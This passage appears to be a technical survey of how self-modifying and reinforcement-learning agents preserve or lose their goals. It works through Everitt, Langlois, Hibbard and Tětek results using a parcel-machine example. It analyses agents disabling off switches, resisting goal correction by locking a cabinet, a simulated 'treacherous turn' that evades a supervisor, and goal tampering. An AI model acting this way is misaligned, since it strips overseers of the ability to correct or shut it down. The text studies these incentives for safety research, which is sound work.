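On Monday the planner is also offered 3.5 units immediately, in place of the later choice. A planner who does not foresee the change of mind compares 3.5 with 4, turns the offer down and ends up with something worth 3. Economists call this planner naive, and Strotz called it a "spendthrift". A sophisticated planner foresees the change, compares 3.5 with 3 and accepts.

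Strotz described two strategies for people who recognise the problem. They can *precommit* by restricting or penalising their later options. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. If people cannot precommit, they can use *consistent planning*, choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out. He also proved that the conflict disappears only if the person discounts at a constant rate, so that the relative weight of any two dates never changes.

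The ignorant agent resembles the naive planner, since both expect a future that their later selves will not bring about, and the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated planner. But the conflict has a different source. Economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time (Shefrin, 2025). The parcel machine discounts at a constant rate, so time alone never changes its preferences, and a conflict can arise only if it rewrites itself. It can also precommit without losing any value by selecting its successor, so a realistic machine obtains the full 6 rather than a compromise.

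Strotz's planners always judge by their present preferences, so none of them corresponds to the hedonistic agent. Strotz doubted, though, that the present self has any special authority. He saw a person over time as an infinity of individuals, which makes it hard to say whose preferences should count.

### Ignoring or considering a later change of goal

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw the same distinction between agents that score the future by their current reward function. If that function changes, such an agent may reverse its own work. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, it might push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. They call this time-inconsistency, or TI. A *TI-considering* agent, which they identify with the realistic agent of 2016, plans for it. A *TI-ignoring* agent closely resembles the ignorant agent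 because it plans as if it will control all its later actions and will never observe a later reward function.

In 2016 the ignorant value function was considered one of two faulty designs, because an agent using it may damage itself. By 2021 it was considered a possible safety feature, because an agent that ignores later changes to its goal has no reason to avoid the user's correction in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

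TI-ignoring agents can also be simpler, since they need not predict how a later policy will act, and they rely on fewer assumptions. A TI-considering agent might provoke a correction to learn about the world from the user's reaction, so one has to assume that it won't. A TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will not observe later reward functions, so it cannot plan to learn from them. But it optimises a hypothetical future, which may restrict how engineers can train it.

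Hibbard's remedy for false evidence reintroduces the problem in another part of the agent. One predictive model may represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage opposite behaviour if the agent switched models. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model as well as its reward function, whereas a TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive as long as the model influences the world only through the agent's actions.

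### Learning when something else changes the action

Engineers do not usually program one of the three value functions directly. They choose a learning algorithm, and the algorithm's update rule determines how the agent treats changes to its behaviour. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied this with a model they call the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to an ordinary Markov decision process:

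P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that action a actually occurs in state s if the agent's policy is π. Without modification, it equals π(a | s). A supervisor who blocks dangerous moves, a worn motor, or a program compressed to fit small hardware would each change P_A. Since P_A takes the whole policy as input, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act. The model covers changes to what the policy does, but not changes to the reward function.

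Three of the algorithms they study keep a table of estimates Q(s, a). When action a occurs in state s and leads to reward r and a new state s′, each moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′). They differ in the choice of a′:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in s′.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's policy at s′.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually occurs in s′, after any modification.

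Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be optimal if nothing modified the agent's actions. Both credit each reward to the action that occurred and value the next state as if the agent's own choice will take effect there, so their estimates never come to account for overrides, even when the agent experiences them. Empirical Sarsa takes later modifications into account but ignores the one that may affect its current action. A fourth method, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favours those with more total reward. It has no built-in assumption about which action will occur, so its objective takes every modification into account.

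These differences affect whether and how each algorithm has an incentive to resist a supervisor. An agent might steer towards states where the supervisor has less control, for instance by disabling an off switch. It might also shape its policy so that the supervisor does not intervene. The evolution strategy's objective allows both incentives, Empirical Sarsa's allows only the first, and those of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa allow neither. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises these results with the same grouping.

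The convergence proofs require every action to occur infinitely often in every state, and a supervisor who always blocks some action prevents this. Empirical Sarsa also needs a stable solution to exist, and Langlois and Everitt give a case where none does. Action 1 earns 2, action 2 earns −2, and action 3 earns 1 and allows another choice. If the policy is certain to pick action 3, action 2 replaces it. Until then, action 3 looks best, so the learner moves towards always picking it. Once the learner does so, action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 looks better.

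### Three tests of the algorithms

Langlois and Everitt first tested a supervisor who relies on an imperfect simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated and a real task but gets the opposite one 10% of the time. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Aborting earns −3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation and forces the agent to abort if the simulated agent exploits the flaw.

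Each algorithm trained for ten million steps in each of 100 independent runs, and all runs of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column follows from the rewards and the 10% chance of getting the other task:

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
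| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always completed it properly would expect 1.8. The three table-based learners start with this intended behaviour because of how they break ties, and training makes them worse. More experience does not correct the error, because the update rule causes it.

The evolution strategy gets the most reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it can safely stop. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor catches these agents and can see that the reward is faulty.

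The other main experiments used two small grids adapted from a 2017 set of safety tests by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can get a small reward by moving onto a square with a bottle of whisky. After that, a random action replaces the policy's choice 90% of the time, usually moving the agent away from the goal. The whisky corresponds to the motor setting in the parcel example.

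| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both grids. Those that left the off switch alone also damaged themselves, for the same reason. Langlois and Everitt report 15 runs and 100 million steps in their main text, but 10 runs and 10 million steps in their appendix. The appendix reports that the final behaviour was the same in every run, but some runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between behaviours during training in the off-switch grid, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

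Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference was between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy ones such as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

A designer can get the desired behaviour in both grids by recording the two interventions differently. If the whisky grid records the action the policy chose instead of the one that occurred, the drunken stumbling becomes part of how the world responds. Q-learning then learns to avoid the whisky and still ignores the off switch. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state. It would not work for the supervisor who runs simulations, whose decision depends on what the policy does in other states.

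### Policy gradients and later work

Another experiment in Langlois and Everitt's appendix included REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly based on the rewards that follow. The three actions earned 1, 0 and −1, but the environment was more likely to carry out actions that the policy made unlikely. The table-based learners always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and earned −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignore modification. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

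*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which a fixed second policy sometimes takes over, with a probability that depends only on the state. The steps at which it takes over contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so the agent's own policy can remain unreliable in the states where it most often needs help. A common remedy is to also train the agent to imitate the interventions. The missing gradient explains this weakness of training with overrides, but not the REINFORCE result, where the modification depended on the policy itself.

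Kenton and colleagues redrew the model as a mechanised graph. In this graph, the agent's decision affects the next state only through a separate node for the action that actually occurs. An arrow from that node's mechanism to the decision rule means that the agent adapts to the modification. Langlois and Everitt's convergence results imply that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would have no such arrow, because they converge to the same values whatever the modification is.

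## When perfectly rational agents preserve their goals

In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent, which judges its rewrites by its current utility function and foresees their effects, never replaces its policy with a worse one if it optimises perfectly. Their Theorem 16 assumes that the belief ρ and the initial utility function u_1 are modification-independent. It also assumes that the initial policy π_1 has a name and is optimal for the realistic value function at every history. Let h be any history that the agent can reach by step t, with each policy picking the action at its own step. Then

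Q_re(h π_t(h)) = Q_re(h π_1(h))

The left side is the value of the action the current policy picks, and the right side is the value of the action the initial policy would have picked at the same point. Both values use u_1. Since π_1 is optimal, every later policy must also act optimally according to u_1.

The agent may still rewrite itself. The parcel machine can replace its policy W with W′, which also works forever but has a different name. It can also replace u_1 with a function that halves every score, because the same policies are optimal for both. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will act as well by its original goal as before, even though the stored goal may change.

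### The proof by induction

The proof goes forward one step at a time:

1. At step 1 the initial policy picks the action, which is optimal by assumption.
2. Assume that π_t picks an optimal action at the history reached by step t. This action is a pair (ă_t, π_{t+1}).
3. Suppose that π_{t+1} would act suboptimally after some percept e′. No policy does better than π_1 after any percept, and π_{t+1} does worse after e′.
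4. The agent gives e′ a positive probability. Selecting π_{t+1} therefore has a strictly lower expected value than selecting π_1 with the same world action.
5. This means that (ă_t, π_1) would have been a better action, which contradicts the assumption in step 2. So π_{t+1} acts optimally after every percept, and the argument repeats for step t + 1.

For example, the parcel machine might consider a successor that works forever if the first parcel arrives and idles forever if it doesn't. The successor has a 0.4 probability of idling forever. Selecting it is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 6 = 3.84, compared with 6 for keeping W, so the machine rejects it.

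Step 3 relies on modification-independence because it compares a history that records the name of π_{t+1} with one that records the name of π_1. The best attainable value is the same after both histories only if the names affect neither percepts nor utility.

### Why an optimal policy exists

The theorem would apply to nothing if no policy were optimal. With infinitely many names, the agent has infinitely many actions, and an infinite set of actions may have no best one. For instance, if the nth action were worth 1 − 1/n, each action would be worse than the next.

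Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem in their appendix by considering only world actions, of which there are finitely many. Some sequence of ordinary policies has values that approach the highest possible value. Since there are finitely many rules for step 1, infinitely many policies in the sequence share one of them. Infinitely many of those also share a rule for step 2, and so on. Together, these shared rules form a policy. For every n, this policy agrees with infinitely many policies in the sequence for the first n steps, so its value differs from theirs by at most γ^n/(1 − γ). It therefore attains the highest possible value.

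Every self-modifying policy has the same realistic value as some ordinary policy, so none can exceed this value. Everitt and colleagues therefore take the assembled policy as the rule for world actions and add a name to it.

### Histories that the agent never reaches

The equation holds only for histories that the agent's own choices can produce. Let T be a policy that works and selects itself if the machine has never idled, and idles forever otherwise. Selecting T is worth 6, the same as keeping W, because a machine that runs T never idles. A perfectly rational machine may therefore switch to T.

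Everitt and colleagues consider this harmless because the bad instructions never affect what the agent does. That is right within their model, where the chosen action always occurs. But if the motor could jam for one step, a machine running W would resume work afterwards and one running T would not. A realistic machine would prefer W if it knew about the jams, but would have no reason to if it considered them impossible.

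### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard (2012, Proposition 4) proved that an agent never changes its policy function if it does so only for a strict increase in value. Suppose the agent, π*, did switch to π′ after some history. Then π′ would have a strictly higher expected value than π*, and so a higher value after at least one possible observation. But after any observation π* picks, by definition, the best available pair of action and next policy function, so π′ can't do better.

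Hibbard's proposition shows that some optimal policy does not modify itself: the one that resolves every tie in favour of no change. It doesn't cover optimal policies that resolve ties differently. Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, which is more useful for safety because designers may not control how an agent breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents, because under a rule against changes that bring no gain, an agent that is indifferent between successors never changes itself. Only the realistic agent remains safe without that rule.

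### Does the equality hold always or almost surely?

Tětek and colleagues derive Theorem 16 differently, by setting the permitted error to zero in their own theorem about imperfect agents. They show that, averaged over the histories the agent may reach, π_t does at least as well as π_1. Because π_1 is optimal, π_t can't do better than π_1 at any single history. The two policies must then do equally well except perhaps on a set of histories with total probability 0, so the equality holds "almost surely". They say that a counterexample to the stronger claim that it always holds is easy to find, but do not give one.

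A counterexample needs a percept that the agent considers impossible. Suppose the parcel machine's sensor can report "fire", but the machine assigns this reading probability 0. A successor that works normally but idles forever after "fire" still has the full value of 6, so the machine may select it, even though the successor does worse than W after that reading.

Both papers rule this out by using a finite set of percepts and requiring the belief to give every percept a positive probability. The probability of a reachable history is then a product of finitely many positive numbers, so a set of histories with total probability 0 can't contain a reachable one. The equality therefore holds at every reachable history, and Everitt and colleagues' wording is correct for the model that both papers define. Tětek and colleagues' remark applies to a broader model in which beliefs can give a percept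 probability 0.

Whether an event is impossible or merely improbable matters a great deal in theory but makes little difference to expected value. If "fire" has a probability of one in a million, a policy of idling after it lowers expected value by about 0.0000054. A perfect optimiser won't accept even this loss, but an agent whose margin of error is larger than the loss may accept it, and Tětek and colleagues show that such agents can deteriorate.

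### A predictor that reads the program

Without modification-independence, an agent can gain by installing a policy that acts against its own goal. Suppose an agent has a token worth 1, and a predictor reads the policy in force at step 2. The predictor pays 10 at that step only if the policy will hand back the token at step 3. Leaving out discounting, the results are:

| Policy in force from step 2 | Payment at step 2 | Token at step 3 | Total |
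|---|---|---|---|
| K, which keeps the token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H, which hands it back | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that would otherwise run K gains 9 by selecting H at step 1, or 8.19 with discounting at γ = 0.9. The agent uses the realistic value function and makes no mistake, but the theorem's equation fails. At step 3 the payment has already arrived, so keeping the token is better by 1. The initial policy, which is optimal at every history, would keep it, but H gives it back.

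The belief violates modification-independence here because the same world actions lead to different payments depending on which name the agent selected. The agent could get the same payment by switching to a utility function that scores handing back above keeping. Its original goal then gives it a reason to abandon that goal, as in Omohundro's case of an agent that adopts a taste for retaliation to deter attackers. Hibbard excludes such cases by assuming that the environment cannot read the program.

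A utility function can also violate the assumption. In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic used the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that not pressing it is irrational at the moment she decides, because she must keep the goal to get a blue wall. Southan holds that an unpainted wall on the second day is not a failure for Marian, because she no longer has the goal by then.

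On Southan's view, how much the unpainted wall counts against Marian depends on the goal she has at the time. Modification-independent utility functions can't depend on the agent's goal at the time, so Theorem 16 assumes the critic's view and does not prove it. Southan's view is also hard to turn into a stable objective. Suppose the parcel machine counts only what happens while it still has its goal. If it maximises deliveries, it prefers to keep the goal, for a total of 6, than to drop it after the first step, for a total of 0.6. If it minimises missed deliveries, it prefers to drop the goal, because the total is then 0.4 instead of 4. Under a fixed u_1, maximising deliveries and minimising missed deliveries would always rank the options the same way.

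Another commenter suggested that the paper was describing Theorem 14, about hedonistic agents. Southan disagreed because the paper does not predict that agents will change their goals.

### Rewrites with unknown effects

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly which policy each name stands for. Consider again a patch that has a one in ten chance of making the parcel machine idle forever and otherwise changes nothing. If the machine knows the odds, installing the patch while it works through the first step is worth

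0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 5.46

and it declines. So uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the argument, as long as the agent can keep a policy that it knows to be optimal. If the machine is certain that the patch is harmless, though, it values both options at 6 and may install it.

People usually install patches because they expect an improvement. Suppose this patch, when it works, raises the chance of a delivery to 0.7, so that working forever is worth 7. Installing it is now worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 7 = 6.27, so a machine that maximises expected utility installs it, even though one in ten such machines will never deliver another parcel. The theorem does not apply because the initial policy was not the best possible one, and few real programs have the best possible policy.

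For some programs, an agent cannot even calculate the probabilities. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats agents as programs that may run forever without producing an output, whereas every name in the 2016 model stands for a complete policy. The paper then considers an automated gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, that must approve or reject replacing program p with program q. Its impossibility result uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that some programs behave in ways that depend on their own description.

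Such programs cause trouble because a program q can run the gate on the pair (p, q) and then act so that the gate's decision is wrong. If the gate approves q, q idles forever, and if the gate rejects q, q works forever.

This limits any computable version of the realistic agent, but it doesn't force the agent to lose its goal. A gate can reject every program it cannot verify, though it will then also reject some good ones, including the q that would have worked. The agent loses little this way if its current program is already good, but it may lose much more if it still needs to improve.

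### The claim of "if and only if"

In their abstract, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the value function anticipates the consequences of self-modification and uses the current utility function. The "if" direction is Theorem 16, so it depends on all of that theorem's premises. The predictor example shows that it fails without modification-independence.

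The "only if" rests on the theorems about hedonistic and ignorant agents, which show that both value functions have optimal policies that can perform arbitrarily badly. This is weaker than "only if" suggests, because an ignorant agent that breaks ties in favour of no change never harms itself, and a hedonistic agent has no reason to change a utility function that already gives 1 everywhere. The claim is therefore true of guarantees that cover every optimal policy and hold for utility functions in general.

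Even with that reading, it compares only the value functions that Everitt and colleagues define. They decided against a penalty on rewrites, but with one, an ignorant agent would not rewrite itself, even though it doesn't anticipate what a rewrite does. It would be harmless despite failing the "only if" condition.

### Resistance to correction

"Harmless" in this claim means harmless by the standard of u_1. Everitt and colleagues name three cases in which designers may want something else. The first is a mistake in u_1 itself, which an agent that preserves its goal will also preserve.

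Suppose the designers wanted parcels in the left chute but gave the machine a function that rewards only deliveries to the right one. They plan to install the correct function at the end of the current step. Under u_1, accepting the correction is worth 0.6, since all later deliveries will go to the left. Spending the step on locking the cabinet and then working as before is worth 5.4. The machine would still prefer to lock the cabinet even if doing so took 21 steps.

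Theorem 16 shows only that the machine will not make the correction on its own. It does not prove that the machine will resist correction by others, because nobody else can change the agent in the 2016 model. Resistance also requires a way for others to intervene and an action that stops them without too great a loss to the machine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the argument that AI systems will resist shutdown. An agent may be unlikely to pursue self-preservation even if doing so would improve its chances of achieving a goal. It may have a broad set of goals, and anyone making the argument needs to specify how the agent weighs them when they conflict. For the parcel machine, u_1 determines this weighting, so one can calculate how long the machine would spend on the lock.

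One reply is to give the agent a goal that accepts updates, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines formally. The paper calls a goal *interruptible* if the possibility of an update through a designated channel never changes which actions are optimal. The parcel machine's goal is not interruptible, because a possible update makes locking the cabinet optimal. A goal is *recursively corrigible* if it accepts updates and any agents it gives its holder a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without the condition on created agents, a machine that accepts every correction could still build another that doesn't.

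An agent that welcomes updates to its goal could also cause them deliberately. *Corrigibility Transformation* tests for this by capping the value of a changed goal at the value of keeping the present one. If the cap changes which actions are optimal, the goal gives an incentive for *goal tampering*. In the predictor example, an agent that changes its goal to get the payment expects 10 instead of 1. Capping the 10 at 1 removes the advantage of changing, so the original goal fails the test. The parcel machine's goal passes when the only available change is a swap to idling, because the swap's value of 0.6 is already below the cap of 6.

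Theorem 16 limits what such a goal can look like. If u_1 is modification-independent, a realistic agent won't install an update that lowers its expected u_1-utility. A designer could write the update into u_1 from the start, so that u_1 scores left-chute deliveries once the designers send a certain message, but the machine would then have a reason to provoke the message if left-chute deliveries succeeded more often. The other options are to let utility depend on whether an update has occurred or to use another value function, as the TI-ignoring agents in the 2021 paper on reward tampering do. Those agents do not protect themselves from accidental changes.

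### Learning values and exploring

The second drawback arises if designers want the agent to learn its goal. If learning means later replacing u_1 with a better function, a realistic agent judges the replacement by u_1 and finds it worse. It therefore has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

Hibbard's reply, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, is to put the learning inside one fixed function. He builds on a proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and weights each by its probability given the history. Hibbard notes that a single utility function which never changes can express the same thing:

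u′(h) = Σ_u P(u | h) u(h)

Suppose the designers want parcels in one of the two chutes, and the machine considers both equally likely. It can spend the first step asking them. The table compares an initial function that rewards only the left chute with the mixture u′:

| What the machine does | Value by "left chute only" | Value by the mixture u′ |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, then uses the chute the designers name | 2.7 | 5.4 |
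| Never asks and always uses the left chute | 6 | 3 |

The machine avoids learning under the first function but has an incentive to learn under the mixture. Theorem 16 then helps the designers, because a realistic agent also preserves its learning rule. But it will preserve that rule just as firmly if the rule is wrong, so designers who misjudged what counts as evidence of their wishes again face the problem of correcting it.

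Learning can also suffer as a side effect of other changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues that when agents can edit their own learning process, edits that raise immediate or expected performance can erode the statistical conditions for later learning. For example, an agent that expands its capacity without limit may reach a point where a finite number of corrections no longer generalises to new cases. A perfect realistic agent would weigh the loss of later learning against an edit's benefits, at least to the extent that learning serves u_1. An agent that can't predict this loss lacks that protection, and neither agent protects learning that matters only to its designers.

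The third drawback is that an agent that maximises expected utility under its present belief may not explore enough to discover that the belief is wrong. Engineers often correct for this by making the agent try other actions at random. Suppose the parcel machine's program idles on a random tenth of all steps to see whether anything useful happens. The machine believes nothing will, so by its own estimate this program is worth 5.4. If it rewrites itself during the first step to stop exploring, the value is 0.54 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.94. A realistic machine therefore makes the change, and it never discovers anything useful that idling would have revealed.

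Everitt and colleagues list this drawback without offering a remedy, but Hibbard's 2012 paper suggests a possible one. He uses a training utility function that motivates the agent to learn about its environment, and suggests that in many real settings the agent should keep it as part of its mature utility function. Exploring then counts towards the agent's own score, so giving it up would lower that score. The designers have to decide in advance how much a new observation is worth compared with a delivered parcel, and a realistic agent will keep the weighting they chose.

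## How small errors can degrade a self-modifying agent

Theorem 16 covers agents that optimise perfectly, which no real program does. Tětek and colleagues showed in 2020 that how much an imperfect agent can lose by rewriting itself depends on the kind of error it makes. If it optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong information, the most it can lose stays the same however long it runs. But the possible loss grows exponentially over time if the agent makes slightly suboptimal choices, until it achieves nothing.

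### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues give each imperfection a size:

- An *ε-optimizer* makes suboptimal choices. The action it takes at a given history is worth at most ε less than the best one available there.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent has the wrong utility function. Its scores differ from the correct ones by at most ε at every history.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent has the wrong belief. At every history, the probability it gives to any set of next percepts is at most ε too high or too low.
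- An *impatient* agent has the wrong discount factor γ, which is smaller than the correct factor γ*.

The last three agents optimise perfectly according to what they know, so Tětek and colleagues call them bounded-knowledge agents.

The loss at step t is the difference between the best value attainable from that step onward and the value the agent will obtain, with no discount for the steps that have already passed. This measure leaves out damage the agent has already done. If the parcel machine has permanently broken its conveyor belt, it can make no more deliveries, so its loss from then on is zero.

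### How a small loss grows

The main bound follows from how little a late loss counts at the start:

1. Suppose that an ε-optimizer has run for t − 1 steps, and that on average its current policy will obtain δ less than the best attainable value.
2. Compare it with an agent that behaves identically for t − 1 steps and perfectly from step t on. Such an agent is possible because, under modification-independence, earlier rewrites don't change what is attainable in the world.
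3. The second agent gains δ from step t on. At step 1, this gain counts only γ^(t−1) δ.
4. The first agent was an ε-optimizer at step 1, so no alternative could have been better by more than ε. Therefore γ^(t−1) δ ≤ ε.

The loss can't exceed the highest possible value either, so the expected loss at step t is at most

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this bound. It has two actions, one with utility 1 and one with utility 0, and the environment always returns the same percept. In the parcel machine example, every parcel now arrives when the machine works, so working forever is worth 10. The machine has a series of policies W_1, W_2, W_3 and so on, each of which selects the next. The first 44 work and the rest idle.

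With γ = 0.9, the machine loses 10 × 0.9^44 ≈ 0.097 as seen from step 1, so it is an ε-optimizer for ε = 0.1. Each step brings the failure closer:

| Step | Loss of the machine | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| 40 | 5.90 | 6.09 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

For the first 44 steps, the machine's deliveries are perfect. Someone who watched only its behaviour would see nothing wrong until it stopped.

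A smaller error delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The next table shows how many steps such a machine must work before it can idle forever and still count as an ε-optimizer at the start. Since the highest possible value depends on γ, the table gives ε as a share of that value.

| Discount factor | ε = 1% of the maximum | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps |
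| 0.9 | 44 steps | 66 steps | 88 steps |
| 0.99 | 459 steps | 688 steps | 917 steps |

At γ = 0.9, making the agent ten times more accurate adds only 22 steps. Making it more patient helps much more.

If someone reinstalled the original policy, W_1, at step 45, the machine would work for another 44 steps, and its value would rise from 0 to about 9.9. Tětek and colleagues prove that restoring the initial policy lowers the value by at most ε at any history where that policy is still an ε-optimizer, and may raise it by far more. Their model includes no operator who could do this. They see their result as another reason to study how people can correct such systems.

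### Why errors in knowledge do not grow

The bounds for wrong utility and wrong belief both start from a limit on how far an agent can misjudge any policy's value. If that limit is d, the agent can lose at most 2d by choosing the wrong policy, because it may value the best policy up to d too low and the one it chooses up to d too high.

With a wrong utility function, each step's score can be off by up to ε, so d = ε/(1 − γ) and the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 2, and an agent can lose exactly that much. Suppose that delivering a parcel gently has a correct utility of 1 and delivering it roughly has 0.8, but the agent scores both at 0.9. It may then always deliver roughly, losing 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2.

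A wrong belief can do more harm because its errors accumulate within a forecast. If each step's probabilities are off by 0.1, the forecast for the tenth step can be off by 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. Tětek and colleagues give the bound

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is about 9.5 for the same numbers. This is slightly too low, because they drop a factor of 1 − ε when they add up the errors. With that factor in the numerator of the second term, the bound is about 10.5, which is more than the machine has to lose.

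The machine can lose almost everything. Suppose working always succeeds and idling never delivers anything. The machine wrongly believes that each step of work has a one in ten chance of jamming it permanently, and that each idle step has a one in ten chance of starting an automatic feed that delivers every parcel from then on. Under these beliefs, working forever is worth 4.7 and idling is worth 5.3, so the machine idles and loses 10. (The model requires every percept to have a positive probability, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to 10 but not reach it.) With ε = 0.01, the corrected bound is about 1.8.

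For wrong discounting, let k be the number of steps after which the impatient agent's weights have halved. It then cares as much about the first k steps as about all later steps together. When γ is close to 1, the greatest possible loss is approximately

(2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*)

For example, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 prefers seven perfect steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by perfect ones forever. It values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses more than 86 out of a possible 100. The largest possible loss for these two factors is about 87.

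None of these three bounds depends on the time step t. A perfect optimizer selects only successors that are also optimal according to its own utility function, belief and discount factor, so rewriting adds no new mistakes, and the errors in its knowledge are no larger at step 45 than at step 1. But the bounds can be very large from the beginning, so an agent with a wrong belief may be useless from its first step.

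Tětek and colleagues add up the bounds for an agent with several imperfections, and only the part for suboptimal choices grows with time. They point out that changing the agent's discount factor γ can sometimes improve this combined guarantee. A higher factor slows the growth but raises the bound for errors in the utility function. With ε = 0.1, that bound is 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99.

### How much is due to rewriting

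The example of the 44 policies doesn't show that rewriting causes the loss. A fixed policy F that works for 44 steps and then idles never rewrites anything, but it has the same loss as the self-modifying machine. Its loss is 0.097 at step 1, about 0.72 at step 20 and 10 at step 45.

F meets the theorem's condition because the theorem requires the agent to be an ε-optimizer only at the empty history, before anything has happened. Tětek and colleagues introduce ε-optimizers less formally as agents that come within ε of the best value in any situation they could get into. Whether rewriting matters depends on which condition one uses:

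| What must be ε-optimal | Greatest loss of a fixed agent | Greatest loss of a self-modifying agent |
|---|---|---|
| The initial policy, at the start only | 10 | 10 |
| The initial policy, at every history | 0.1 | 10 |
| Whatever policy is in force, at every history reached | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Self-modification makes a difference in the middle row. This row corresponds most closely to Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16, which assumes that the initial policy is optimal at every history. Policy F fails this condition because its loss is already 0.108 at step 2, but W_1 meets it. Whatever the history, W_1 works and selects W_2, which leads to 44 steps of work in total and a loss of 0.097. A fixed agent that meets this condition has to act well at step 45, because it still runs the same policy. The self-modifying machine no longer runs W_1 by then, so the quality of W_1 at step 45 doesn't help.

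The theorem that combines all four imperfections also needs the stronger condition. It states that an agent that cannot rewrite itself keeps its guarantee over time. This holds if the agent's fixed policy is ε-optimal at every history, but the theorem assumes ε-optimality only for the empty history, and F is a counterexample to that version.

The contrast between bad choices and bad knowledge also depends partly on how the errors are defined. Errors in utility and belief must be small at every history, whereas the error in optimisation must be small only at the start. Suppose a utility function is correct for 44 steps and rewards idling after that. At step 1, it misjudges any policy by at most 0.097. But a perfect optimiser with this function idles from step 45 on and loses 10, measured from that step. If errors in knowledge also had to be small only at the start, they could grow just as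 fast as errors in optimisation.

The result shows that a designer who has checked the initial policy in every situation still has no guarantee about its successors. It doesn't show that rewriting makes every imperfect agent worse. The guarantee in the bottom row of the table requires the agent to select only successors that are themselves ε-optimizers. An agent that tolerates a total loss of ε at step 1 can accept a successor that loses ε/γ from step 2, and that successor can accept a still worse one.

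Tětek and colleagues doubt that an agent in their model could protect itself by knowing how unreliable it is and keeping a margin of safety, because its reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could reason about its limits more precisely than about the rest of the world would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

### Worst cases and typical cases

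The bound applies to the average over all possible runs, and a single run can go much worse. Suppose the sensor reports "fire" at step 1 with probability 0.01, and the machine selects a policy that idles forever after that report and works otherwise. Its expected loss at the start is 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09, so it is an ε-optimizer for ε = 0.1. But in one run out of a hundred, it loses everything from step 2 on. Tětek and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their theorem has to be about the average, although their version mistakenly swaps the common and rare percepts.

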